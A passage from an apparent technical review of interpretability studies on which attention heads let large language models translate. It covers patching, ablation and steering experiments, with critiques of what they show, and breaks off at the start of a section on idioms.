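Besides the "Nothing" prompt, one template changed "How do you say 'cloud' in Chinese?" to "How do you eat 'cloud' in Chinese?", and another asked the model to translate the word "into a silent rock". The question about eating still names Chinese but no longer asks for a translation, while the "Nothing" prompt no longer names a language. A list of heads compiled from both kinds of prompt will therefore mix heads that respond to the output language with heads that respond to the task.

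Zhang and colleagues sorted the crucial heads into three groups by what they attend to from the last position:

- Source heads attend to the word to be translated, such as "cloud".
- Indicator heads attend to the language label and to punctuation such as the colon.
- Positional heads attend mainly to neighbouring tokens.

The indicator heads make sense, since the label changes between the two prompts. The source heads are more surprising, because "cloud" is in both prompts. They can have an effect only if their output changes when the label does, for instance because they copy less from "cloud" when there is no language to translate it into.

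The heads' roles describe their attention patterns. Zhang and colleagues did not test the roles separately, for example by changing the source word and checking that only the source heads respond. They infer that the MLPs combine what the heads supply into an English-like representation, because MLP outputs were similar to the vectors for English words. The similarity was highest in layers 16 to 26 when the model translated "book" from German or Russian into Chinese. They also did not remove the English-like part to see whether the translation got worse.

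### Replacing only part of an activation

Ordinary path patching replaces a head's whole output, including parts unrelated to translation. In the final version of *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, the researchers replace only part of it. They collect the differences between a component's activations on translation prompts and on matching prompts without translation. They then split these differences into directions that recur generally and directions specific to the dataset, and intervene only on the general ones.

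Let $a_+$ be the activation on the translation prompt and $a_-$ the activation on the "Nothing" prompt. The columns of the matrix $W$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general directions. The patched activation is then

$$\tilde a = WW^{\mathsf T}a_- + (I - WW^{\mathsf T})\,a_+$$

The first term is the part of $a_-$ in the translation-related subspace, and the second is the part of $a_+$ outside it. Suppose an activation has two entries, with $a_+ = (3, 5)$ and $a_- = (1, 2)$, and only the first entry is related to translation. An ordinary patch would replace both entries and give $(1, 2)$, while the subspace patch replaces only the first and gives $(1, 5)$.

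This precision carries a risk. Makelov, Lange and Nanda point out that patching a subspace can change the output as though the model's value for some feature had changed, when the patch has really activated a normally dormant pathway. For example, let $a_+ = (0, 0)$ and $a_- = (2, 0)$, and suppose that later components read only the second entry. An ordinary patch has no effect, because the second entry is 0 in both cases. But patching along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ with the formula gives $\tilde a = (1, 1)$. The second entry is now 1 and the output changes, although nothing that later components read differed between the two prompts.

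Zhang and colleagues derive their subspace from real differences between activations rather than by searching for the direction that changes the output most, which should make such accidents less likely. A simple check is to compare each result with the ordinary patch. The earlier version of the study used ordinary path patching, and it is somewhat reassuring that both versions place the crucial heads in the same layers and find that they make up less than 5% of the total.

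### Knocking out and fine-tuning the selected heads

To check the list, Zhang and colleagues knocked out the heads one after another, starting with the most important, by replacing each head's output with its average over the "Nothing" prompts. According to *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, accuracy on the word prompts fell from about 90% to below 30%, while knocking out random heads changed it by less than 2 percentage points. The heads clearly matter for these prompts, but the researchers used the same contrast between a language and "Nothing" to select the heads and to test them, so the knockout can't show whether the heads handle the language or the task.

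They also fine-tuned only the selected heads on translated text. The 64 heads they recommend tuning make up about 6% of the heads in Llama 2 7B but only 2% of its parameters. An earlier version of the study compares this with other training methods. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Parameters trained | Chinese to English, BLEU | German to English, BLEU | MMLU, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
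| None | 15.6 | 24.8 | 45.9 |
| All | 20.4 | 35.4 | 42.6 |
| Selected heads | 21.3 | 37.1 | 46.0 |
| As many parameters in random components | 16.9 | 32.5 | 45.9 |

Training the selected heads gave better translations than training the whole model, without the loss of general knowledge. For Chinese to English, the score rose from 18.7 BLEU with the top 8 heads to 21.3 with the top 64, and was no higher with the top 160. Training the heads chosen for English to Chinese also improved translation between English and Czech or Japanese, by about as much as training every parameter did.

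The last row, though, is the most important evidence about mechanism. For German to English, training random components gained 7.7 points, compared with 12.3 for the selected heads. Training can make a component useful for translation even if it contributed little before. The selected heads are a good place to add translation ability, but this doesn't show that they already contained it. For Chinese to English, random components gained only 1.3 points, compared with 5.7 for the selected heads, a proportionally much larger advantage.

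### From words to whole sentences

Lasnier and colleagues extended the search to whole sentences and separated the two kinds of information that the "Nothing" prompts combine. They studied eleven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Llama 2 families in 20 translation directions, to and from English for each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof. The clean prompt gives five example translations before a new sentence. Its only labels are "Q" for each source sentence and "A" for each translation, so the model has to infer the task and the language from the examples.

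Lasnier and colleagues use two corruptions. Mixing languages removes the target language, and using unrelated sentences removes what they call sentence equivalence. Both corruptions leave the new sentence at the end unchanged.

They patch at the token where the clean and corrupted predictions differ most. With $c$ for the clean prompt, $\tilde c$ for the corrupted one and $y$ for the reference translation, its position is

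$$i^* = \arg\max_i\ D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid c, y_{<i})\ \|\ P(\cdot \mid \tilde c, y_{<i})\big)$$

There they record how far each head's average clean output raises the log-probability of the correct token in the corrupted run.

In each case, only 5 to 10 of the model's many hundreds of heads stood out, and they were largely the same in all 20 directions. Lasnier and colleagues call the heads that respond to the mixed languages "language heads" and those that respond to the unrelated sentences "translation heads". A single example pair in the prompt was enough to identify them. The results were less clear where the model is weak. In the smallest models, more heads had an effect, and some lowered the probability of the right token. Almost no head stood out for English to Swahili, which the Qwen models handle badly.

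To compare the two sets, they took the top 5% of heads in each and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was 0.13 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and typically below 0.2 for the other models. An index of 0.13 means two sets of equal size share about 23% of their members. Two random selections of 5% of heads would share about 5% of their members, giving an index of 0.026. So the sets are mostly distinct but overlap more than expected by chance.

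The index is also a rather blunt measure of the separation of the leading heads. Fewer than ten heads have a large effect, so most of the top 5% have small ones, and noise in ranking those will push the index towards its chance value. The researchers' interventions on the leading heads are a better test of their separation.

### Steering and ablating about 1% of the heads

Lasnier and colleagues first tested whether the heads' average outputs could make a model translate without an instruction. They gave it a sentence labelled "Q" and an empty "A", with no examples. At every generated token, they added the average clean output of the selected heads to the residual stream at those heads' layers. With about 1% of language heads and 1% of translation heads, the model's translations were about as good as those it produced when instructed to translate.

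Steering the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in this way gave an average of 34.9 BLEU for translation out of English. Five example translations in the prompt gave 37.5, but that average also covers translation into English, so the two aren't exactly comparable. The smallest Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters, did much better with steering than with an instruction, because it is too small to follow instructions reliably.

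Steering only one of the two sets of heads usually failed. Steering just the translation heads often produced a correct translation of the English sentence, but into Chinese or Spanish instead of French. When only the language heads were steered, the model sometimes produced just "Vrai" ("True"), which is French but not a translation. These failures are what one would expect if the language heads supplied the target language and the translation heads supplied the task of translating.

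The division is not complete, however. Of the five published examples of steering with language heads alone, three are full and accurate French translations. One possible reason is that the averages come from prompts full of translations, so the language heads' outputs may also contain some information about the task. Another is that when a model is given an English sentence and steered strongly towards French, it may translate the sentence because a translation is a likely continuation.

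In the opposite test, they set the selected heads to zero and instructed the model to translate in the ordinary way. The results depended on the translation direction.

| Heads removed | English into another language | Another language into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapses, and the model fails to stay in the target language | Quality declines gradually, and the output stays in English |
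| Translation heads | Quality declines gradually, with much repetition of the source | Quality falls drastically, but the output stays in English |

Removing 1% of the language heads was enough to produce sentences that change language partway through. One began in French, continued with the Spanish "dióxido de carbono" and ended in English. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the models' mostly English training data, which makes English the default that the language heads have to override. Removing these heads therefore does much less harm when the target is English. Restoring language heads also had a smaller effect when the target was English, which supports this explanation. *Language Defaults Before Content* supports it too, since it found that a default towards English appeared several layers before the choice of other languages.

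The explanation accounts for the language heads but not for the other half of the table, where removing translation heads does more damage to translation into English than out of it. The reason for that difference is not obvious. The scores are also hard to compare because BLEU is low even for accurate text in the wrong language. The sharp drop in the upper left of the table therefore mainly reflects a failure to write in the target language, not necessarily a loss of meaning.

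Individual outputs again don't fit the averages neatly. Without the translation heads, the model reduced two English sentences about the aims and method of science to "La science a pour but de comprendre le monde qui nous entoure" ("Science aims to understand the world around us"). This loose summary keeps only part of the meaning. Without the language heads, the model produced an English paragraph explaining the scientific method, which is wrong in both content and language.

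### Heads that align words

In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) first used attention patterns to look for heads that link each word of the translation to its counterpart in the source, and intervened only afterwards. For example, when the source is "The cat sleeps" and the next word of the translation is "chat", such a head attends to "cat".

As *Token Alignment Heads* defines it, the score of a head $h$ is

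$$\mathrm{TS}_h = \frac{g_h}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of output tokens that have a counterpart in the source, and $g_h$ is the number of those for which the head's attention peaks on that counterpart. GPT-4o supplied the correct pairings. A head counts as a token alignment head if its score is above 0.1, so it needs to find the right source token only one time in ten.

These heads made up less than 8% of the total in every model Liu and colleagues examined, and most were in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 20 heads for different language pairs usually had a Jaccard index above 0.8, so the pairs shared about 18 of the 20. Masking the top heads lowered BLEU by as much as 17 points, while masking random ones had almost no effect. With the top 30 masked, Llama 3.1 8B copied the English source word for word.

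Liu and colleagues also tracked the heads during the training of a new model. The heads' share rose to about 8% in the first 8,000 steps, while the chrF++ score for translation rose from 12.6 to 45.8. Their share later fell to 2.6%, but most of the heads that remained had been present since early in training. The heads and the ability to translate appeared together, which fits the masking results but on its own would show only a correlation.

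*AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) uses the same score to decide when a simultaneous translation system has received enough of a sentence to produce the next word. It keeps eight heads per language pair in a Gemma model. In a diagnostic sample, these heads put about 17% of their attention on the source sentence and 81% on other parts of the prompt. The attention peak within the source sentence helps find the matching word, but it accounts for a small part of the heads' attention.

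An alignment head's attention pattern shows which position the head reads from, but gives little evidence of whether the information there is literal. A head that attends to "teeth" in "by the skin of his teeth" copies from the residual stream at that position, to which earlier layers may already have added the meaning of the whole phrase. Alignment heads are therefore not necessarily the literal part of the translation mechanism, even though they connect word with word.

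### Why the lists of heads disagree

Lasnier and colleagues compared their heads with those from earlier work by running their own method on the same models. For English to Chinese in Llama 2 7B, four of the top five heads from Zhang and colleagues were language heads, and the head they ranked eighth was the third most important translation head. This is a reasonable match for two methods that use different prompts, and it suggests that replacing 中文 with "Nothing" mainly affects the target language. Three of the top five heads from Wang, Li and colleagues' 2024 study of translations into the wrong language were among the leading translation heads.

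The exception is head (31, 8), the most important in Zhang and colleagues' list. Restoring it had almost no effect in Lasnier and colleagues' experiment.

Path patching measures direct effects, while ordinary patching measures total effects. For head (31, 8), the two methods measure nearly the same thing, because the head is in the last layer. The only component after it is that layer's MLP, and path patching lets effects pass through MLPs too. The difference between direct and total effects therefore can't explain this case.

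The difference in patched values is a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues remove the head's output on a particular word, whereas Lasnier and colleagues insert its average output over many sentences. If head (31, 8) helps produce the specific next word, such as "cloud" in one prompt and "snow" in another, removing its output will harm the translation. But its average output over many sentences doesn't encode any particular word, so inserting that average won't restore the right one.

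The prompts and scores may also contribute. If the head attends to the label 中文, that label is missing from prompts that contain only "Q" and "A". If the head raises all logits by a similar amount, it will change the logit of the right word without changing its probability, so its effect will appear only in the logit score. Patching the head with its output from a single matched prompt and scoring the same run both ways would show which of these explanations is right.

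None of the token alignment heads appear on Lasnier and colleagues' list, at least in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model where they checked. They attribute this to the different aims of the two searches, and the details of the methods help explain why. An alignment head copies something different for every word, so its average output carries little information. The sentence to be translated is also the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so a head that reads it the same way both times has no effect. The average can restore the information that the examples were translations, or that they were in French.

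| Search | What changes | How a head qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The language label or the request to translate | Its output on the altered prompt changes the right word's logit |
| Lasnier and colleagues, language heads | The language of the example translations | Its average clean output makes the right token more probable |
| Lasnier and colleagues, translation heads | The content of the example translations | Its average clean output makes the right token more probable |
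| Liu and colleagues | Nothing | Its attention peaks on the matching source token |

For another comparison, Brinton and colleagues keep the translation fixed and change the source sentence, which should favour heads that carry that sentence's content.

The lists therefore don't contradict each other. Masking alignment heads ruins translation even though they are absent from the other list, so a head's absence from such a list is no evidence that translation can do without it. This also means that Lasnier and colleagues' term "translation heads" is narrower than it sounds. These heads help establish that the answer should be a translation of the question, while other heads have to retrieve the question's content.

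Removing quite different heads can cause similar failures. Models repeated the source text both when Liu and colleagues masked alignment heads and when Lasnier and colleagues removed translation heads. Models may copy by default when any part of the translation process breaks, so the way a translation fails is a poor guide to the role of the missing head.

### Matching meanings or matching words

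Lasnier and colleagues interpret their translation heads as representing equivalence of meaning, but the corruption that identifies these heads does not justify that interpretation. Suppose one example translates "The cat sleeps" as "Le chat dort", and the corrupted prompt instead pairs the English sentence with "Il pleut beaucoup" ("It's raining a lot"). This changes the meaning, but it also changes the topic and removes the French words for "cat" and "sleeps". In other examples, it can remove matching names and numbers too. A head that responded only to corresponding words would react to this change just as strongly as a head that responded to meaning.

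The two kinds of match come apart in idioms. The possible pairings look like this:

| English sentence | French sentence | Do the words match? | Does the meaning match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps | Le chat dort | Yes | Yes |
| The cat sleeps | Il pleut beaucoup | No | No |
| He survived by the skin of his teeth | Il a survécu de justesse | Only in part | Yes |
| He survived by the skin of his teeth | Il a survécu par la peau de ses dents | Yes | No |

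Most of the experiment compares pairs like the first with pairs like the second, so the heads it finds could track either column, or both. The result gives no reason to call them "semantic" rather than "literal", and the label "sentence equivalence" is justified only if it covers both.

The rule for choosing a token doesn't help with this, because in a sentence with an idiom it may select a word such as "survécu", which appears in both the literal and the idiomatic versions.

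The best evidence on the other side is that the steering vectors transfer between languages. Lasnier and colleagues combined language vectors from one translation direction with equivalence vectors, the average outputs of the translation heads, from another. For example, they could pair the language vectors for English to French with the equivalence vectors for English to Japanese. The model still translated into the language specified by the language vectors, about as well as when both came from the same direction. The main exception was Wolof, which the model can barely write.

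The leading translation head's average output vectors were also similar across translation directions, with cosine similarities generally between 0.7 and 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated). For the leading language head, the similarity was high when two directions shared a target language and otherwise mostly close to the level for unrelated text.

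Work on function vectors supports the same conclusion with single words. A function vector summarizes a task as the sum of the average outputs of the heads that matter most for it. Todd and colleagues introduced this method in 2024, and Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) apply it to translation in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*. Their clean prompts pair English words with correct French, German or Spanish translations, and their corrupted prompts shuffle the translations so that each English word is paired with the wrong one. They select the heads whose average clean output does most to restore the right answer, then add the resulting function vector to the residual stream while the model processes a new word without examples.

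A vector from English–French prompts raised the rank of the correct translation in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For "password", the tokens that gained most in Llama 3.2 3B included the Spanish, Chinese and Czech words and the beginning of the Japanese word. This is probably because shuffling breaks the link between each word and its translation but leaves the target language obvious. Heads that supply the language therefore have little to restore, so the method doesn't select them. Similarly, when Lasnier and colleagues steered with translation heads alone, they got correct translations into the wrong languages.

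Laiyk and colleagues found that six to eight of the top ten heads for each translation direction, depending on the model, were the same for all the directions they compared. Removing the vector's direction from the residual stream made correct translations less likely in several languages, while accuracy on general benchmarks changed by no more than 1 or 2 percentage points. The gains in rank are easy to overrate, because a word that moves from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 counts as a large improvement even though the model is still very unlikely to produce it.

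The transfers make it unlikely that the equivalence vectors contain a mapping from English words to Japanese words, or a rule about where the next Japanese word comes from in an English sentence, because either should be useless for French. Their contents must be general enough to apply to languages with very different vocabularies and word orders, which fits a shared representation better than a separate mechanism for every language pair.

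These results don't show that the rest of the process is equally general. An equivalence vector is averaged over many sentences and stays the same for every sentence the model then translates, so it can't contain the meaning of any of them. It works more like a switch, and a switch shared by all languages could still turn on computations specific to English and French. All 20 translation directions also include English, so transfer between pairs such as Arabic–Chinese and Hindi–Russian is untested.

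Lasnier and colleagues looked for further signs of language neutrality by converting the vectors into vocabulary tokens. The leading language head for English to French produced "French", "Quebec" and "à". The leading translation head produced a mixture of scripts and fragments, including "Pérez", "impactful" and "Pokémon". They see the variety of languages as support for a language-independent signal. But a vector that doesn't correspond to any words would produce a similar mixture, and they describe the tokens from the smallest Gemma model as largely noise.

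A vector that works across languages may still be specific to word-for-word translation. That kind of translation works the same way in every language pair, so a vector that triggered it would transfer from Japanese to French as easily as one that triggered translation by meaning.

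## Are the translation components specific to translation?

These searches used only translation prompts, so they do not show whether the same heads do the same work in other tasks. Brinton and colleagues expect that they do. Under their interlingua hypothesis, a model converts the source sentence into features that it also uses for text in a single language, then generates the target sentence from those features. They build on an earlier account in which the first half of a model's layers form increasingly abstract representations of a text, and the second half use those representations to choose the next token. If translation reuses this process, a model does not need separate components for each language pair, and the components that matter for translation should also matter for tasks in one language.

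### One translation, two source sentences

Their patching experiment keeps a correct translation fixed and changes the sentence that the model reads. Suppose the translation is "Le chat dort". One prompt ends with the matching source, "The cat sleeps", and the other with an unrelated sentence, such as "The train was late". Both begin with the same two example translations. If $r$ is the fixed translation, the score is

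$$M = \log P(r \mid \text{matching source}) - \log P(r \mid \text{mismatched source})$$

where each term adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in $r$ under teacher forcing. The output language and the examples don't change, so $M$ measures how much the translation's probability depends on reading the right sentence.

Brinton and colleagues then used attribution patching to estimate each head's effect on this score for all 56 ordered pairs of eight languages (English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew), with 100 examples per pair. In Llama 3.1 8B, the leading heads are in layers 13 and 14. This agrees well with *Language Defaults Before Content*, in which patches to the same model began to supply a sentence's content at layer 14. In Aya 23 8B, the leading heads are in layers 15 to 20.

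The patch changes only the last position of the prompt, the colon before the translation, but the score covers the whole translation. The model predicts "chat" and "dort" from later positions, where heads can attend directly to the source sentence. The estimates are therefore probably more informative about how the translation begins than about the rest of it.

### Three controls

A head could have a large effect because it responds to any change in the source sentence, or because it helps with copying as well as translating. Brinton and colleagues tested for this with three controls. In the first, neither source sentence matches the fixed sentence, which is still in a different language from them. In the second, the source and target languages are the same, so the right output is a copy. The third combines both changes. The last column below gives the average size, ignoring sign, of the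 published effects for the ten leading heads in Llama.

| Condition | Source sentences compared | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Matching and mismatched | 0.67 |
| Unrelated sentence in another language | Two mismatched | 0.13 |
| Copying | Matching and mismatched | 0.09 |
| Unrelated sentence in the same language | Two mismatched | 0.03 |

In Llama, the effect for these ten heads is 5.2 times as large in translation as with an unrelated sentence in another language, compared with 3.0 times over all heads. In Aya, the ratios are 4.3 and 2.5. The ten heads are the ones with the largest gap between these two conditions, so an above-average ratio is expected.

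The unrelated-sentence control rules out heads that make "Le chat dort" more or less likely whenever the source changes. But if neither of the control's source sentences, "The train was late" and "It is raining", makes "Le chat dort" likely, swapping one for the other can't change its probability much through any component.

Copying is a more demanding comparison, because a copy depends on the source sentence at least as much as a translation does. The small effect on copying could mean that other heads do the copying, or it could be an artefact of the gradient. Brinton and colleagues take the gradient in the run with the matching source. After two examples of copied sentences, the model may give the next token a probability close to 1. The log-probability would then be flat, and even heads that copying depends on would get low scores. Actually patching the ten leading heads would settle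 this and take little compute.

The heads are also largely the same in every translation direction. The most widely shared ones rank in the top 20 for all 56 language pairs, and each nearly always pushes the same way, either towards the correct translation or against it. Hebrew and Hindi differ most from the other languages. The overlap is hard to reconcile with a separate circuit for each pair, at least for the computation at the last position.

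Models also share components across languages when they process ordinary text. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) located the mechanism for a grammatical rule in one language, then intervened on it in others. Across fifteen languages and four models, the interventions transferred for subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender and questions about a verb's object. They transferred better between more similar languages, which suggests that some languages share these features more than others.

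### Removing the heads

To test whether translation depends on these heads, Brinton and colleagues selected the ten that did most to favour the correct translation for each target language. They replaced each head's output at every token position with its average over translation prompts. BLEU fell for all eight target languages in both models. Replacing ten random heads from the same layers lowered BLEU by about half as much, so about half of the drop was not specific to the chosen heads.

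They then ablated the same heads in two tasks that involve no translation. One is GlobalMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge in many languages. Ablating these heads reduced the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one more than ablating random heads did. If the replacement values were also averages over translation prompts, some of the damage may come from inserting a signal that doesn't fit the task, rather than from removing something the model needed.

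The other task, MultiBLiMP, pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one and measures how much more probable the grammatical one is under the model. Before any ablation, the average difference in log-probability was 8.64 for Llama and 7.08 for Aya. The ablations changed it as follows.

| Heads replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that favour the correct translation | −0.092 | −0.026 |
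| Ten random heads from the same layers | −0.069 | −0.045 |
| Ten that work against the correct translation | +0.179 | +0.072 |
| Ten random heads from the same layers | −0.006 | −0.024 |

The heads that favour translation had about as much effect as random heads, and less in Aya. Brinton and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on the direction of the effect, which was negative in all eight languages for both models. But the random heads also lowered the margin in seven of the eight languages in each model, so the direction is also weak evidence that the heads are specific to translation.

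The heads that lower the probability of the correct translation provide better evidence of overlap. Removing them raised the grammaticality margin in every language, by far more than removing random heads changed it. Even this may not reflect shared grammatical features. If these heads make the model less confident in whatever it predicts, removing them would increase both the probability of a correct translation and the preference for a grammatical sentence.

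### Selective response and exclusive use

The patching and question-answering results are compatible because a head can respond selectively to translation without being used only for translation. Changing the heads' output matters far more in translation than in the three controls, but the model also needs these heads to answer multiple-choice questions. The controls can't establish that the heads are used only for translation, because none of them contains a quiz question.

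An invented example shows how a general-purpose head can pass the unrelated-sentence control perfectly. Suppose a head copies a summary of the preceding sentence to the last position, whatever the task. It writes $(1, 0, 0)$ for the sentence about the cat, $(0, 1, 0)$ for the train and $(0, 0, 1)$ for the rain. Suppose too that each unit in the first entry raises the log-probability of "Le chat dort" by 3. The estimated effect is the gradient times the difference between the head's two outputs:

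$$\text{cat and train: } (3,0,0)\cdot(1,-1,0) = 3$$

$$\text{train and rain: } (3,0,0)\cdot(0,1,-1) = 0$$

The head's output changes by the same amount in both cases, but only the first change is relevant to "Le chat dort". If the next prompt is a question in English about what the cat is doing, the head writes $(1, 0, 0)$ again, and the answer depends on that output. So a head can respond selectively in this experiment and still be used for tasks other than translation.

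This experiment could also miss a head that is specific to translation. A head that only signals that the task is translation would write the same vector for the cat and the train, so its effect here would be zero. The translation heads that Lasnier and colleagues found by corrupting the example pairs could include such heads. They removed the heads only during translation, so their experiments don't show whether other tasks need them.

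### How specific components are in general

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggests that components found for one task often matter for other tasks too, which would make Brinton and colleagues' results less distinctive. It extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. It compared the damage to each task from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing the other five tasks' circuits. When integrated gradients selected the heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

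Much of the overlap came from MLPs, which appeared in the circuits of both related and unrelated tasks. Circuits made up of individual neurons were more specific, but they varied so much between examples that they hardly described the task. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

The comparison is indirect, because none of the six tasks was translation and Brinton and colleagues removed only heads. Still, it limits what their ablation can show. The interlingua hypothesis predicts damage to question answering, but such damage would also be expected if whole heads and MLPs are rarely specific to any one task. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about heads that make a model reuse material from its prompt. Searches based on different relations between words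 returned different sets of heads, but the sets shared a core that worked across relations.

Heads that link languages can be just as important when only one language is present. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) hid a fact in a long text in one language and asked for it in another. They looked for heads whose attention peaked on the source word corresponding to the word the model was producing, much as in the search for token alignment heads. They then masked the top 25 heads in tasks that used only one language. For the English tasks, they found the heads using a Chinese text and English answers.

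In Llama 3.1 8B, masking these heads reduced accuracy on English maths problems from 73.2% to 3.6%. Masking 25 random heads left it at 69.2%, and masking 25 heads that retrieve facts within English left it at 56.0%. The effect was much smaller in Qwen 2.5 7B, where accuracy fell from 33.6% to 24.0%.

These heads are clearly not used only for crossing between languages. It is less clear whether the maths problems use the same computation as translation, because the model often stopped producing coherent text when the heads were masked. Patel and colleagues had another language model classify Qwen's failures on general-knowledge questions. In German, 64% of the failures were incoherent after masking the cross-language heads, compared with 13% after masking the ordinary retrieval heads. In English, the figures were 31% and 10%. Masking a head that the model needs to write coherent sentences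 will affect almost any task, so the effect is weak evidence of what the tasks have in common.

In *Token Alignment Heads*, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that removing the alignment heads harmed translation disproportionately, while the effect on other multilingual tasks varied. Some heads may therefore be more specific to translation than others.

Specificity may also be easier to find in units smaller than a head. When Laiyk and colleagues removed a single translation direction from the residual stream, correct translations became less likely but general benchmarks barely changed. A head can write many directions, and removing the head removes all of them. So a translation signal could be fairly specific even if every head that carries it also does other work.

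### Translation scores and monolingual training

Brinton and colleagues also tested the hypothesis without intervening on any component. If a model translates through shared features, its BLEU score for a language pair should depend on how well it handles each language, with little left over for the pair. They predicted the scores for pairs of 18 languages from the model's GlobalMMLU accuracy in the source language, $l_S$, and the target language, $l_T$:

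$$\text{BLEU}_{ST} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_S\, l_S + \beta_T\, l_T$$

This explained 73.9% of the variance in Llama, and adding a term for the product $l_S l_T$ raised the figure only to 74.1%. In Aya, the explained variance was 51.0% with or without the extra term.

The product is a narrow test of pair-specific effects, because it would miss an advantage for close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese. A second, more general analysis gives each of 24 languages one number as a source and one as a target, based on its average BLEU scores. These numbers explain 93% of the variance for Llama and 88% for Aya, leaving little for pair-specific effects to explain. But a model with a separate mapping for every pair could produce the same pattern, if each mapping were about as good as the model's knowledge of the two languages allowed.

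The last test was to fine-tune models on Xhosa, a language they handle poorly. One version of each model trained on ordinary text, 80% of it in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German, with no aligned translations. The other trained on Xhosa sentences paired with their English translations. Both used 100 million tokens.

| Direction and model | Before | Monolingual text | Parallel text |
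|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa to English, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| Xhosa to English, TinyAya 3B | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| English to Xhosa, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| English to Xhosa, TinyAya 3B | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |

When Llama translated into English, training on monolingual text raised BLEU 99% as much as training on parallel text did. When it translated from English, the figure was less than 40%, though the BLEU scores there are too low to support much of a conclusion. For German and Thai, which Llama already translated well, neither kind of training helped consistently.

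The Xhosa-to-English result suggests that the main obstacle was processing the Xhosa input, and that Llama could already generate English from the result of that processing. It doesn't establish that Llama translates through an interlingua. The 2013 matrix method has no shared representation of meaning, but better Xhosa word vectors could improve its translations too. Those vectors come from monolingual text, and only the matrix requires word pairs. Brinton and colleagues also limit their claim to models that have finished pretraining, since a model may need parallel text to develop shared features during pretraining.

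### Heads for particular languages

Brinton and colleagues studied two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 3 billion, and they think models probably also translate by other mechanisms. Their hypothesis itself allows for some specialised parts. A model that translates through shared features still has to read and write each language, so it may well have heads for Hindi, even if it has none for translating Hindi into German.

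In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) masked each attention head in the last 12 layers of a compressed version of Aya 23 8B, one at a time. After masking each head, Naufil tested the model on 500 questions about short passages, in matching English and Hindi versions, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge the answers. Some heads affected only the English score, some only the Hindi score, some both and some neither.

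These categories are hard to rely on without an estimate of how much the scores vary by chance. In one published example, masking any of eight different heads changed the right answer, "insoluble uranium compounds", to "soluble uranium compounds". In another, masking any of five heads corrected a wrong answer about a treaty. In the uranium example, the model probably scored the two answers almost equally, so a small disturbance could change which one it gave. It seems unlikely that eight heads each store the same fact about uranium. The last 12 layers also exclude most of the heads that Brinton and colleagues found to be important for translation in the same model.

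Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) give better evidence for language-specific heads in a larger study, *Focusing on Language*. They used gradients on Wikipedia text to estimate how much each head helps a model predict a given language. They set aside the heads that were important in every language and switched off the top 2% of the rest. In Aya 23 8B, switching off the heads for Chinese raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token, from 8.66 to 14.1 on Chinese text. Switching off the same number of random heads raised it only to 8.94. Across three models, predictions in almost every language worsened most when that language's own heads were switched off.

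The heads that Liu and colleagues set aside matter beyond translation. Switching off these heads, about 1% of those in Aya, lowered the average quality score for summaries in seven languages from 78.5 to 66.2. So language-specific heads exist alongside general ones, which fits the interlingua hypothesis and a mixture of mechanisms equally well.

Language-specific heads also influence which language a model writes in, even when it isn't asked to translate. Mistral 7B often summarized non-English articles in English, and only 35% of its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in Vietnamese. After Liu and colleagues switched off the 5% of heads most important for English, all of its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in Vietnamese. In contrast, when Lasnier and colleagues removed language heads, models could no longer stay in the target language unless it was English.

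## How models hold figurative and literal readings of an idiom

The patching experiments on translation used words and sentences with one main reading, so the same heads and layers could be found in a model that translates every idiom word for word. Other researchers have patched phrases with two readings, but they studied English comprehension rather than translation. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of these studies. An older study examined idioms in translation, but it used dedicated translation systems.

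### Scoring two readings of one phrase

Oh and colleagues took 245 English idioms whose literal meaning people had rated as plausible. They put each idiom into a sentence that breaks off just before giving a reason, and had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, write two paraphrases:

- Idiom: "He would kick the bucket because he was so"
- Figurative paraphrase: "He would die because he was so"
- Literal paraphrase: "He would kick the container because he was so"

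A continuation such as "old" or "sick" fits the figurative reading, and "angry" or "mad" fits the literal one. To find such words for every idiom, they ran the larger model on both paraphrases, subtracted one set of logits from the other, and kept the 20 tokens that most favoured each paraphrase. If $C_f$ and $C_l$ are the two sets of tokens, the scores for a sentence $s$ are

$$F(s) = \sum_{c \in C_f} P(c \mid s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad L(s) = \sum_{c \in C_l} P(c \mid s)$$

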